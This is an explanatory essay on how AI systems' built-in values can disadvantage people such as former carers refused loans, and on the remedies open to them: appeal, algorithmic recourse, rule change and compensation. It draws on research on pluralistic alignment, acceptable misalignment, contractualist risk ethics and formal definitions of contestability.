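# Contestability, recourse and compensation for people disadvantaged by an AI system's values

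## How an AI system's values can disadvantage people, and the remedies open to them

Organisations use AI systems to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, a welfare payment, a job interview or a donor organ, and very many people use the same few chatbots. No system that serves so many people can satisfy all of their values, so some people are disadvantaged even when it works as its makers intended. They may be able to challenge the decision, learn what would get them a better one, press for different rules, or receive compensation for their loss.

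A decision subject is a person whom an AI system makes decisions about or affects through its actions, whether or not that person uses the system. The operator is the organisation that deploys the system and is accountable for its decisions. Residual misalignment is the conflict between a system's behaviour and some people's values that remains after reasonable efforts to remove it. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 172 papers, defines alignment as an ongoing process that has to balance the competing ethical and political demands of different groups. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) goes further and calls full alignment impossible in theory as well as in practice.

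### Where the values come in

A system's values are the priorities its behaviour puts into effect, whoever chose them and whether or not they are written down. The broadest choice is the system's goal. NHSBT, the public body that runs organ donation in the UK, ranks most patients waiting for a liver by a Transplant Benefit Score. The score is the patient's estimated five-year survival with a transplant from a specific donor, minus their estimated five-year survival on the waiting list. Because someone chose to define benefit this way, even a correctly calculated score gives no credit for years of life gained after the fifth. That may well count against younger patients, who can have decades to gain, and donor livers did move from younger patients to older ones after the score was introduced.

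Developers also have to decide what a model should count, how heavily to count it, and what would make the results fair. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how Amsterdam made these choices, which the data alone could not have settled, when it built Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications for investigation. The model scored applicants on 15 characteristics, including their assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. The city deliberately left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. It also had to choose a definition of fairness, since some mathematical definitions are incompatible, and it chose to spread wrongful investigations equally across groups. The first version failed that test because it was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants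 with a non-Western nationality as those without one. The team then reweighted the records in the training data until Dutch and non-Dutch applicants ran the same risk of being wrongly flagged.

A score has no effect until somebody decides how high it must be before the operator acts. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) shows why that threshold is a value judgement. Take a lender that wants to refuse people who will default. It can refuse a defaulter (a true positive, TP), refuse someone who would have repaid (a false positive, FP), lend to someone who repays (a true negative, TN) or lend to a defaulter (a false negative, FN). Give each outcome a value, suppose that the lender wants the highest expected value, and it should refuse whenever the probability of default is above

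p* = (TN − FP) / (TN − FP + TP − FN).

Suppose that a repaid loan is worth 10 to the lender, a default costs it 40, and a refusal is worth 0 whether or not the applicant would have repaid. The lender then approves applicants whose risk of default is below 10/50, or 20%. If it also counts the harm to a creditworthy person it turns away, and values that at −10, the threshold rises to 20/60, or about 33%. An applicant with a 25% risk of default would then get a loan that the lender would have refused under the first set of values, even though the predicted risk is the same.

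Language models also take on values through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and the language model is trained to give answers that the second model scores highly. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) illustrates the effect of averaging these preferences. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like caveats, the model learns to be direct, and the 40% get a product that suits them badly every time they use it. A few thousand raters may shape a model that billions of people use.

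### How much the choice of raters matters

If Gârbacea's argument is right, different raters would produce a different model. Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2026). They showed each of 1,095 people in the United States and Germany five prompts on gender-related subjects, each with a response from a language model without safety filtering. Participants rated every response on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and stereotypical bias, for 27,375 ratings in all. People who saw the same response rated it differently in about 85% of cases.

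Some of the disagreement was linked to participants' gender, race and politics. The paper's headline figure is that men rated responses "18% less toxic" than women did. The regression tables in the extended version (2025) show an odds ratio of 0.82, meaning that men's odds of choosing a higher toxicity category over a lower one were 18% lower than women's. Men's average toxicity score was not necessarily 18% lower. The odds of a higher rating for emotional awareness were 44% greater among Black participants than among White ones, and 27% greater among conservatives than among liberals.

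The researchers then trained seven open models, of 1 to 14 billion parameters, separately on equal numbers of ratings from each group. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the results on scales from 0 to 1. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's.

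These effects are modest. Training on everybody's toxicity ratings cut toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the gap between the women's models and the men's. How the researchers merged the ratings mattered more than who gave them. When they used a majority vote instead of the full set of ratings, the cut shrank to 0.158. A decision that looks like data cleaning can therefore do more to suppress minority views than the choice of raters does. Members of the same group also disagreed considerably with each other, so there was no single "conservative view" of a response for a model to learn.

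The scoring also has a standard built into it, because GPT-4o-mini judged how emotionally aware the responses were. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time on a sample of 50 responses, but the Black and conservative participants might not have shared its judgement. The scores therefore don't show that some groups train better models. Ali and colleagues do establish that changing the raters changes a model's behaviour, at least for two countries and for models that are small by current standards. They did not measure whether any user ended up worse off.

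### A lender and 400 former carers

A hypothetical lender uses a model to decide 10,000 loan applications, and the model refuses 3,000. It refuses 600 applicants who would have repaid, perhaps because of a wrong entry in a credit file. It refuses the other 2,400 correctly by the lender's standard. But 400 of them are former carers, who stopped work for a time to look after a child or a sick parent, and they fail only because the lender gives weight to unbroken employment.

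The 600 have a complaint of error, which claims that a decision was wrong by the operator's own standard. The 400 have a complaint about values, which claims that the standard itself is unfair or gives weight to the wrong things, even if the operator applied it correctly. A more accurate model would help the 600 but not the carers, and it might find the gaps in the carers' records more reliably.

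Which of the two complaints a person has depends on how the operator states its standard. The lender in the example counts a gap in employment against an applicant as a matter of policy, and not only as a predictor of repayment. If the lender cared only about repayment and used employment history just to predict it, a carer who would have repaid could say that the lender had misjudged her, and she would belong with the 600. Real operators may not say which they are doing, and a decision subject then cannot tell which complaint she has.

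Pursuit's *What is the law when AI makes the 'decisions'?* (2021) frames the carers' difficulty by asking "on what grounds can the decision be contested?" if an algorithm has followed the process its makers programmed. It also raises the more radical possibility that people might contest the use of the algorithm itself.

Amsterdam faced that complaint. The city consulted its Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, then cut the number of variables in Smart Check and removed age. The council still objected. It wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued", and that the whole method was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Using better factors or making fewer mistakes cannot answer an objection to the method itself. The city went ahead with a pilot, found that the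 system was still not fair and effective, as Pulitzer Center reports, and gave it up. The entry *Researchworthiness* in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register gives September 2023 as the end date. The council got the outcome it wanted, though apparently because the model performed badly and not because the city had accepted its objection.

### Four remedies

An appeal is a request for a past decision to be made again. It depends on contestability, the practical ability of a decision subject to challenge a decision and have it reconsidered. Some writers define the word more narrowly; *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) limits it to the provision of information. The decision subject has to start the process, and then the operator or an outside body must act, often through human review, which is reconsideration by a person with the authority and information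 to change the decision. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls this "a credible second look" and recommends that reviewers have guaranteed access to the record. Without such access, an appeal can be ineffective. In a case that Pursuit dates to 2014, seven Houston teachers and their union argued successfully that they could not meaningfully challenge dismissals based on an algorithm's performance scores, because the company behind the algorithm treated its equations as trade secrets. Appeals suit complaints of error. If they worked perfectly, the lender would reverse all 600 mistakes but refuse the 400 carers again, because a reviewer who applies the same standard reaches the same result. A reviewer with the power to set the standard aside could help a carer, but the lender would then be starting to change its rules one case at a time.

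Algorithmic recourse is advice on what a person could change so that the system decides in their favour next time. The operator supplies the advice, and the person has to act on it. (Lawyers use "recourse" to mean the righting of a wrong, for example by compensation.) *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes recourse from appeal by what the person believes: someone who seeks recourse takes the decision as correct, while someone who contests it takes it as incorrect. Recourse is therefore unsuitable for the 600, because they would have to adapt to the lender's mistake. It may help the carers somewhat, since the lender can tell them how many years of unbroken work would be enough, although they cannot change their past. A carer who follows that advice gets her loan late and bears the burden of qualifying, and the standard she objected to remains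 unchanged.

The remedy that fits a complaint about values is to change the rules. This mostly affects future decisions, and only the operator, or a regulator, court or legislature with power over the operator, can do it. The lender might drop the weight on unbroken employment, or stop counting years spent on care as a gap. Individuals rarely have much influence over such rules. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed 65 submissions to the Australian government on its AI ethics framework. Many submitters wanted people to be able to contest an algorithm's design, including its training data and decision rules, but a number also warned that individuals would struggle to do so with systems this complex and opaque, and some proposed class actions. The 14 experts interviewed for *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) also distinguished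 individual from collective challenges, and stressed that explanations and challenges are not effective if the policy behind a system follows the wrong values. Collective pressure can work quickly. In 2020 the English exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to set students' grades, offered no process for appealing against them, and scrapped the results after protests. However, changing the rules also disadvantages other people. If the lender has a fixed sum to lend, every carer it now approves displaces another applicant.

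Compensation is money, goods or services actually given to a person to make up for a loss, and it leaves the decision unchanged. The operator, an insurer or the state has to provide it. It suits a complaint of error fairly well. If one of the 600 borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, for example, somebody could calculate the loss. The submissions that Lyons and colleagues studied asked for compensation for harm "erroneously caused". By the lender's standard, nothing erroneous happened to the carers, so they need some other basis for a claim, such as that others gain from a rule that disadvantages them. Payment could make up for their loss while the lender keeps applying the rule, but whether that resolves their complaint or only pays them to drop it is open to dispute.

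One experiment gives some reason to doubt that people will put up with a system they dislike as long as they can appeal. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, asked people in the UK to choose between a public servant and an AI program that would often decide welfare claims faster but wrongly reject more of them. Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to accept the program, by 5.7 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers told some participants that claimants could seek redress from a human if they felt that a rejection was unfair. The participants believed this, but it made no statistically significant difference to their choices. The choices were hypothetical and the harm was error, for which appeal ought to be most reassuring, so the result does not settle whether access to remedies makes the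 carers' disadvantage acceptable. They have lost out under a rule that the lender applied correctly, and each remedy offers them something different: a second hearing under the same rule, advice on how to satisfy it, a chance to have it changed, or money.

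## When misalignment that remains can count as acceptable

The former carers would have no complaint if the lender could find a standard that suited everybody. Van Lier and colleagues argue that the designers of autonomous systems cannot find one, and then ask when people should tolerate what remains. Their argument runs in six steps:

1. Designers could build a machine that is itself a moral agent, or they could give a machine a set of values to act on.
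2. Nobody knows how to build an artificial moral agent, and an autonomous one might not share human values anyway.
3. Any set of values runs into four problems. Somebody has to choose the values, although not everyone affected can take part. A short list is vague and a long one contains conflicts. People's values change. And engineers may be unable to build in every exception and background assumption.
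4. Conflicts between the machine's behaviour and people's values will therefore keep occurring.
5. A conflict does not become acceptable because it was unavoidable, or because the system is closely aligned overall, since a closely aligned system can still do something intolerable.
6. What remains is acceptable only if the risk of harm is limited, if someone can justify it, and if the judgement stays open to revision.

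The four problems do not support the word "impossible" equally well. Designers could in principle update a system as values change, and better engineering might capture more of the exceptions. But even with perfect engineering, people would still disagree over who should choose the values, and which ones. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) strengthens this part of the argument by reasoning that the more people a system has to serve, the fewer specific values they all share, until only abstractions such as fairness and welfare remain, which are too coarse to use as a machine's objective. A system can then be well aligned with one group and badly aligned with another. This reasoning applies better to a lender with 10,000 applicants than to a robot with one owner.

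### Limited, justified and open to revision

Van Lier and colleagues explain their conditions using the example of a playground. Children will fall in any playground, but its builders can keep the drops low and the ground soft. Even if most falls do little damage, it would be wrong to call the playground safe without knowing which children fall, how badly, and whether the builders could reasonably have done more.

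A risk is limited when there are credible bounds on the harm. Likelihood and severity matter, as do the number and vulnerability of the people exposed, how long the effects last, and whether many small harms could add up to a serious one. Reversibility also matters a great deal, and a low probability does not by itself make an irreversible harm acceptable. A fairly frequent failure may be tolerable if its effects are contained and easy to repair. The lender can reverse a refusal in a few days, but it cannot recover the house that a carer lost to another buyer while she waited.

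Whether a risk is justified depends on who bears it, who has the power to accept it and who can obtain protection or redress. The weight on unbroken employment disadvantages the carers, the lender accepted that disadvantage on their behalf, and an appeal under the same rule gets them nothing. The argument needs this condition because van Lier and colleagues also describe acceptable incidents as those "of minimal consequence to society", and 400 refused loans may well fit that description while mattering a great deal to the people refused.

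The judgement has to stay open to revision because circumstances change. Playground equipment that was safe when installed has burned children in hotter weather. Similarly, a rule requiring unbroken employment could exclude many more people as a population ages and more workers stop work to look after a parent. Somebody must therefore have the power to review the judgement, although the condition as stated does not give that power to the people affected.

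The paper is about robots that keep learning after people start using them, and it leaves open whether its approach suits language models. Its Acceptable Misalignment Framework introduces a robot in four stages. First, developers make the robot reliable and match its appearance to its abilities. Second, experts decide where, if anywhere, it may work. Third, an organisation such as a hospital or museum tries it out and phases out unwanted behaviour. Finally, people may have it at home, within the limits that the trial established. Much of this depends on a bounded place and an identifiable group of people, and a chatbot that millions of strangers can use on the day of its release has neither. The three conditions apply more easily to chatbots because none of them requires a body.

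Van Lier and colleagues say little about remedies. They suggest insurance schemes for people harmed when a home robot malfunctions, which would address complaints about errors. When a robot works as intended but helps some people and inconveniences others, they ask for credible reasons why that is acceptable, but do not mention paying the people inconvenienced. They report no trial of the framework and leave open who would oversee it.

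### Residual risk in a standard and a law

The idea that some risk always remains is older than the alignment debate. In risk management, residual risk is the risk left after an organisation has taken measures to avoid, reduce or contain it. Van Lier and colleagues point to two texts that apply this idea to AI. One is the AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by NIST, the US standards agency. In it, NIST recognises that residual risk falls on users and affected communities as well as on the operator. It calls on organisations to document, communicate and monitor that risk, and to compare it with an explicit risk tolerance. But NIST deliberately sets no tolerance itself, leaving that to organisations, communities, regulators and the norms of each sector.

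Article 9(5) of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to ensure that the residual risk from each hazard, and the residual risk overall, is acceptable. This requirement covers the system's intended use and any misuse the provider could reasonably foresee. The Act does not fully settle which principles should guide the judgement of what is acceptable.

These gaps matter to the carers. A lender could set a tolerance of 7% of applicants for wrongful refusals and stay within it with its 600 mistakes. It would never count the carers, because its own standard does not class their refusals as wrongful. "Risk" also describes their position poorly. An applicant picked at random had a 6% chance of a mistaken refusal, but a carer with a long enough gap in her record is refused every time she applies, so nobody can discount her loss as unlikely.

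### What people accept and what is acceptable

If neither text defines "acceptable", asking people is not enough to settle what it means. Taebi (2016), in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, explains why. A survey can measure social acceptance, which means that a community accepts a technology or merely tolerates it. Ethical acceptability has to be established by argument, because it depends on reflection about the moral issues the technology raises.

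People can accept a risk that is not ethically acceptable. In Louisiana, a company asked local communities to nominate sites for a "chemical facility" without telling them that the plant would enrich uranium, and it consulted communities farther away while ignoring those very close to the proposed sites. People may also accept a risk because they need the money. Taebi regards compensation as legitimate when a community bears a burden for others' benefit, but warns that it can become a bribe. If consent were the only criterion for where to store nuclear waste, rich countries could regularly send theirs to poor ones.

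Taebi is just as critical of ethical analysis that leaves out the people concerned, because they have a right to know about a risk, hold different values, and know local circumstances that a philosopher does not. He proposes going back and forth between judgements about particular cases, general principles and moral theories until they fit together, using the public's views as one of the inputs.

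The British experiment in which the promise of redress made no significant difference to people's choices therefore measured acceptance, and it does not show whether redress would make a faulty welfare system acceptable. Similarly, if all 400 carers had taken £100 to drop their complaint because their rent was due, that would not have justified the lender's rule. But the carers' objection alone does not prove the rule wrong, since people who never repay their debts would presumably object to the lender's rules too.

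### Three moral tests

Some invented figures help to compare the arguments. Suppose that by giving weight to unbroken employment, the lender avoids the cost of looking into the reasons for gaps. It passes on the saving, so each of its 7,000 borrowers pays £50 less. Each of the 400 carers has to borrow elsewhere and pays £500 more.

**Total benefit.** According to Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the usual approach in risk analysis is to accept a risk if its total benefits outweigh its total risks, with each outcome weighted by its probability. The borrowers gain £350,000 and the carers lose £200,000, so the rule passes. It would pass even if the carers received nothing, as it would under the Kaldor-Hicks test, which requires only that the winners could compensate the losers. This approach is attractive because it counts all 7,000 borrowers, who are easy to forget when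 the carers' situation is more sympathetic. Hansson objects that it treats gains and losses as if it didn't matter who had them. A polluting factory may benefit a country as a whole, but its neighbours bear all the health risk and receive a much smaller share of the profit.

**Justification to each person.** Contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that the theory compares individuals' objections one at a time, so many small objections do not add up to outweigh a large one. A carer loses £500 under the lender's rule, and no borrower would lose more than £50 without it, so the carer can reasonably reject the rule. But if the lender charged each borrower about £29 and used the money to pay every carer £500, each borrower would still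 be £21 better off and the carers would have no financial objection.

Contractualism also allows people to reject a principle because of what it implies about them. Someone might reject a rule that distributed benefits by race, for example, even if a random rule would have disadvantaged somebody else just as much. A carer could say that the lender counts her years of looking after a child against her. This complaint is weaker than one about race because the lender's motive is to save money, but £500 does not obviously answer it.

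Writers on AI have adopted both weaker and stronger versions of the idea. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) looks for agreements that leave each person better off, in expectation, than their best outside option. This gives little to people with poor options, since a carer whom every other lender turns away would be better off with almost any loan. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) discusses a stricter standard, under which mutual benefit is not enough and an AI system's goals need a justification that no stakeholder can reasonably reject. It adds that where people cannot agree, little may be lost if each party runs its own AI system. That might work for personal assistants, but it would not help the carer, who cannot replace a bank's lending system with her own.

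Hansson starts from a right not to have other people expose you to risk, and asks what can override it. If every risk had to benefit the person exposed to it, traffic would stop, because a pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's journey. He therefore allows people to exchange risks, so that you may drive near me if I may drive near you. These can be different risks. You might live beside a factory whose product you never use, but buy from another factory that pollutes someone else's air. This leads to a rule that you may impose a risk on someone only within a wider system of shared risk-taking from which she herself benefits. Hansson adds that the system must be equitable, because otherwise it could leave all the dangerous work to a lower class whose members were only slightly better off than they would be outside society.

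Taken alone, the lender's scheme fails this test, because it disadvantages carers and gives them no loans. Lending as a whole might pass. If lenders use different rules, a carer refused by one may get credit from another, whose rule turns away somebody else. If they all use the same rule, or buy the same model, carers are in much the same position as Hansson's lower class. Whether the scheme is acceptable therefore depends on what other lenders do, which this lender may not know. Hansson calls his criterion preliminary, and it does not specify how wide the system should be or how equal the shares should be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) describes a fuller version, in which the system may have to remove or compensate for inequalities caused by disease and disability. If something similar applied to care, compensation would be part of what made the system equitable.

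### Sufficient, necessary or one factor among several

Suppose that residual misalignment disadvantages a decision subject, and that she has remedies that work in practice and not only on paper. The claim that remedies make her disadvantage acceptable could mean three different things:

- **Sufficient:** if she has the remedies, the disadvantage is acceptable.
- **Necessary:** the disadvantage is acceptable only if she has them.
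- **One factor:** the remedies strengthen the case for accepting the disadvantage, but it can be acceptable without them and unacceptable with them.

Sufficiency is the hardest to defend. Some harms are irreversible, some payments are bribes, and the carers may object to more than their financial loss. A promise to put things right afterwards may also license careless deployment. For example, suppose 200 of the carers would lose £100,000 between them, and the lender could prevent this by accepting proof that they had received a carer's benefit, at a cost of £20,000. If they all claimed compensation, the precaution would save the lender £80,000, so a duty to pay would encourage it to take care. If only one in ten claimed, the lender would pay out £10,000, and doing nothing would be cheaper. In this example, that is true whenever fewer than one in five people claim, so the objection about carelessness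 is strongest where remedies are hard to use.

Carelessness could be wrong even if everyone it harmed claimed compensation. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses the case of Jeb, an Amish farmer who gains nothing from air travel and loses an arm to debris from a passing plane. One contractualist he cites, Rahul Kumar, would permit air travel if airlines take due care and anyone harmed has a claim to compensation. Another, Yunmeng Cai, argues that people can reasonably reject a risk if a similar benefit was available at lower risk. On that principle, the carers could reject a scheme that compensated them in full but ignored the £20,000 precaution. The definition of residual misalignment supports the same conclusion, since it covers only what remains after reasonable efforts, but it gives people little protection if the operator alone decides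 which efforts were reasonable.

Remedies are not always necessary. Someone who finds a chatbot's answers too blunt, and can easily switch to another, does not need an appeal. A pedestrian who already benefits from the traffic system does not need a payment for the small risks it imposes on her. It is much more plausible that a remedy is necessary when the loss is serious and the remedy is affordable. Endörfer considers a case in which society could permit flying with or without compensation, at roughly the same social cost. Jeb could reject the version without compensation, because the other is better for him and still gives everyone else the benefits of air travel.

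The timing of the payment also matters. In Endörfer's example, ten million people live under the flight paths and each has a one-in-a-million chance of injury. Society could pay $500,000 to each person who is injured or 50 cents to everybody in advance, with the same expected value for each person. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell Jeb after his accident that the 50 cents had already compensated him, and he concludes that contractualists cannot judge a risk only by people's prospects beforehand. The carers' case is simpler, because their loss was predictable from the start and a fair payment in advance would have to be close to the full £500.

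Remedies are therefore one factor among several. Van Lier and colleagues likewise count redress towards justification, alongside who bears the risk and who has the power to accept it. But an operator could then cite any remedy as a reason to accept its system, so it helps to ask what each remedy changes. A successful appeal can help limit a harm by reversing it, a power to change the rules keeps the judgement open to revision, and compensation shifts the loss to someone else. Algorithmic recourse does less, because the carer still bears the burden of qualifying.

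## Contestability and the grounds for challenging a decision

A successful appeal can reverse a harm, but an operator has no reason to reopen a case just because someone dislikes the result. The person challenging the decision needs grounds, and often evidence that only the operator holds.

### Two definitions and two standards of evidence

*Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) restates a broad definition of contestable AI by Kars Alfrink and co-authors, under which a system is contestable if it is "open and responsive to human intervention" throughout its lifecycle and some procedure connects decision subjects with the people who control it. Under this definition, Amsterdam's Participation Council was contesting Smart Check when it objected to the whole experiment before the pilot had flagged anyone.

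Huang and Grote's *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* defines contestability much more narrowly, as the provision of information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that an operator revoke a decision. "Revoke" here also covers correcting the decision, reconsidering it or running the procedure again. For simplicity, Huang and Grote assume that the decision is fully automated. They treat whether the operator should use the model at all as a separate question, which they call justification, because developers have to show that the model is reliable and fair for everyone it is applied to, whereas a person who contests a decision has to find what went wrong in her own case.

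The narrow definition makes it easier to work out what an operator should disclose. But it leaves out the Participation Council's complaint, and a person could have all the information she needs without anyone being obliged to listen to her.

Huang and Grote distinguish two standards for the evidence a person uses to challenge a decision. Evidence meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious possibility of error, so that the operator ought to review the case. It meets the overturn standard if it is enough to reverse the decision. Suppose one of the lender's 600 wrongly refused applicants finds a debt on her credit file that she doesn't recognise. That should trigger a review. To overturn the refusal, she would have to prove that the debt belongs to someone else and that the lender would have approved her without it.

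Huang and Grote include the standard for triggering a review in their definition. This seems right when the operator holds most of the evidence, since the applicant may be unable to prove her case until a review begins. But if the standard were very low, a lender with 3,000 refusals could face many reviews.

### What makes a decision correct

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, by Timo Freiesleben, Kristof Meding and Gunnar König, defines more precisely what an error is. The lender wants to know whether applicant i would repay. Call this fact y(i), with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The normatively correct decision, d*, simply matches the fact:

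d*(i) = y(i)

The lender can't observe this in advance, so it relies on features x, such as income and existing debts. Let p(x) be the true probability that a person with those features would repay, and let τ be the threshold that the lender has chosen. The epistemically correct decision is the one that the features warrant:

d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise

But the lender doesn't know the true probability either. It has a model's estimate, p̂, and a record of the applicant, x̃, that may contain mistakes. The actual decision is therefore

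d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise.

A decision is normatively contestable if it differs from the normatively correct one, and epistemically contestable if it differs from the epistemically correct one. Suppose a lender approves people whose chance of repaying is above 80%. One applicant has an 85% chance, but the model puts it at 75%, so refusing her is epistemically incorrect. Another applicant's features give him a 60% chance, but he would have repaid. Refusing him is normatively incorrect but epistemically correct, because the lender has decided not to take a 40% risk of default.

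The 600 creditworthy applicants whom the lender refused are probably a mixture of the two. Even with a perfect model using the same features, the lender would have refused some of them, and those applicants could not use anything in their files to prove the lender wrong.

Freiesleben and colleagues add two weaker levels, which concern errors in similar cases:

| Level | What has gone wrong | Evidence that can establish it |
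|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision does not match the fact that the operator wanted to know | Overlooked facts |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision is not the one that the person's true features warrant | Wrong data, or disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about some similar case | A counterfactual or an Anchor that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |
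| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for some similar case | A LIME result that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |

An operator that takes its own standard seriously should reverse a decision if someone establishes grounds at either of the top two levels. Grounds at the lower two levels give it much less reason to reverse, because nearly every model gets something wrong.

### Why explanations find errors only nearby

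The table lists three common ways of explaining a decision without examining the model's internal workings. A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the result, such as "you would have got the loan if your income had been $5,000 higher". LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) runs the model on many slightly altered versions of a case and fits a simple linear formula to the outputs. The formula indicates whether each input raised or lowered the score. Anchors searches for a set of conditions that almost guarantees the same decision in similar cases, such as an income below $20,000 combined with two missed payments.

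People can compare these explanations with rules of thumb, such as that very similar applicants should get the same answer, or that a higher income should not hurt anyone's chances. If an explanation conflicts with a rule that actually applies, the model has made a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the mistake need not be in the decision the person wants to contest.

Their counterexamples all use one simple model. Applied to loans, each applicant has a score between 0 and 1 that equals her true probability of repaying, and the lender should approve anyone who scores at least 0.5. The model estimates this probability as twice the score for applicants below 0.5 and as 2 minus twice the score for everyone else, so it approves applicants between 0.25 and 0.75. Two applicants count as similar if their scores are less than 0.1 apart.

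An applicant with a score of 0.2 is refused a loan and learns from a counterfactual that she would have got it with a score of 0.26. The lender should treat two such similar people alike, so one of the decisions must be wrong. In this case, the approval at 0.26 is wrong, and the lender was right to refuse her.

LIME is even less useful to an applicant with a score of 0.6. It correctly shows that a higher score would lower the model's estimate of their chance of repaying, when a higher score should raise it. The estimates are badly wrong, since the model estimates a 90% chance of repayment for someone with a score of 0.55. But it correctly approves everyone between 0.5 and 0.7, so there is no wrong decision near the applicant's score to contest.

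With Anchors, an applicant who scored 0.55 would learn that any score between 0.25 and 0.75 leads to approval. This conflicts with the sound rule that the lender should refuse anyone below 0.5, and it reveals a wrong approval at 0.49. Approving the applicant at 0.55 was still correct.

A less artificial example comes from a decision tree that the researchers trained on a public set of 1,000 German credit records. The tree refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. It is hard to see why asking for more money would make anyone a better risk. However, the tree had no depth limit and was right in only 68% of test cases, slightly worse than approving everybody, since 70% of the records were good risks. The example shows what an explanation can reveal about a poor model, but not how often a lender's model would behave like this.

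The rules of thumb can also be wrong. A lender may be right to treat a 17-year-old differently from an otherwise identical 18-year-old, and a very high income sometimes comes from unstable self-employment. Any threshold separates some people who are almost the same, so the rule about similar applicants fails near it even if the model is perfect.

Explanations can still help someone who wants a review. If one shows that the model would have approved her for a larger loan, there is a serious possibility that refusing the smaller one was the mistake, and that may well meet the triggering standard. It doesn't meet the overturn standard, because the lender could remove the inconsistency by refusing both loans.

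### Wrong data and overlooked facts

Wrong data give a person the clearest grounds for having a decision reversed. She has to prove that her record is wrong and that the model would have decided differently with a correct record. The formal result assumes that the model makes epistemically correct decisions, but an operator can hardly dispute this without admitting that it should not rely on the model.

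It can be harder for a person to find a mistake in a decision than to prove it. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. She would learn of the error from a counterfactual explanation only if it happened to include that ratio. The bank would do better to show her the record and ask her to check it.

Sometimes the record is accurate but leaves out something important. A professor who suspects a student of cheating can look at the student's handwritten notes and earlier drafts, but a detection model that reads only the final text can't take these into account. Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts overruling evidence, meaning that the features the operator used warrant one decision, but adding the new facts warrants another. Huang and Grote describe a similar case in which a hospital's model predicts that a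 man called Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets tend to be low in iron, which can cause anaemia and fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the usual pattern doesn't apply to him. To make this argument, he has to know a fair amount about both nutrition and his illness.

Freiesleben and colleagues support the use of extra facts with a theorem that the best possible model with more evidence makes, on average, no more normatively incorrect decisions than the best possible model with less. Their proof works for a decision threshold of 50%, but the result doesn't hold for every threshold. Suppose a lender approves applicants who have at least an 80% chance of repaying. As far as the lender can tell, each of 200 applicants has an 85% chance, so it approves them all, and 30 default. New evidence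 then reveals that 100 of them have a 95% chance and the other 100 a 75% chance. The lender now approves only the safer group, of whom 5 default, and refuses the other 100, of whom 75 would have repaid. Its wrong decisions have risen from 30 to 80.

The lender is still better off. If it gains 10 from each repaid loan and loses 40 on each default, as in the earlier example, its return rises from 500 to 750. Better evidence helps the operator pursue its own priorities, which may include refusing many creditworthy people to avoid a few defaults.

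This is less of a danger if applicants choose what to submit, since they will mostly submit facts that help them. The lender will know that too, and it probably has no model for estimating how much an employer's letter should raise an applicant's chances. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that such cases often end in negotiation.

### When equally good models disagree

Some of the choices developers make when they build a model are arbitrary, such as the random numbers used to start training. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. If an equally accurate model would have approved an applicant's loan, the lender's refusal partly reflects luck.

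Freiesleben and colleagues use such disagreement to estimate how likely an error is, without knowing which decision is correct. If the correct decision is to approve the applicant, every model that refuses her is wrong. If the correct decision is to refuse, every model that approves her is wrong. Either way, the proportion of wrong models is at least as large as the smaller of the two groups:

P(d̂ ≠ d) ≥ min{P(d̂ = 1), P(d̂ = 0)}

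Suppose 38 of 100 equally good models approve an applicant and 62 refuse her. The estimated lower bound on the probability of error is then 0.38.

That probability describes the process of building a model. If the lender repeated that process many times, at least 38% of the resulting models would misjudge her. This does not mean that her refusal had a 38% chance of being wrong. The refusal came from one particular model, and if refusing her was the epistemically correct decision, the 38 models that would have approved her are the mistaken ones.

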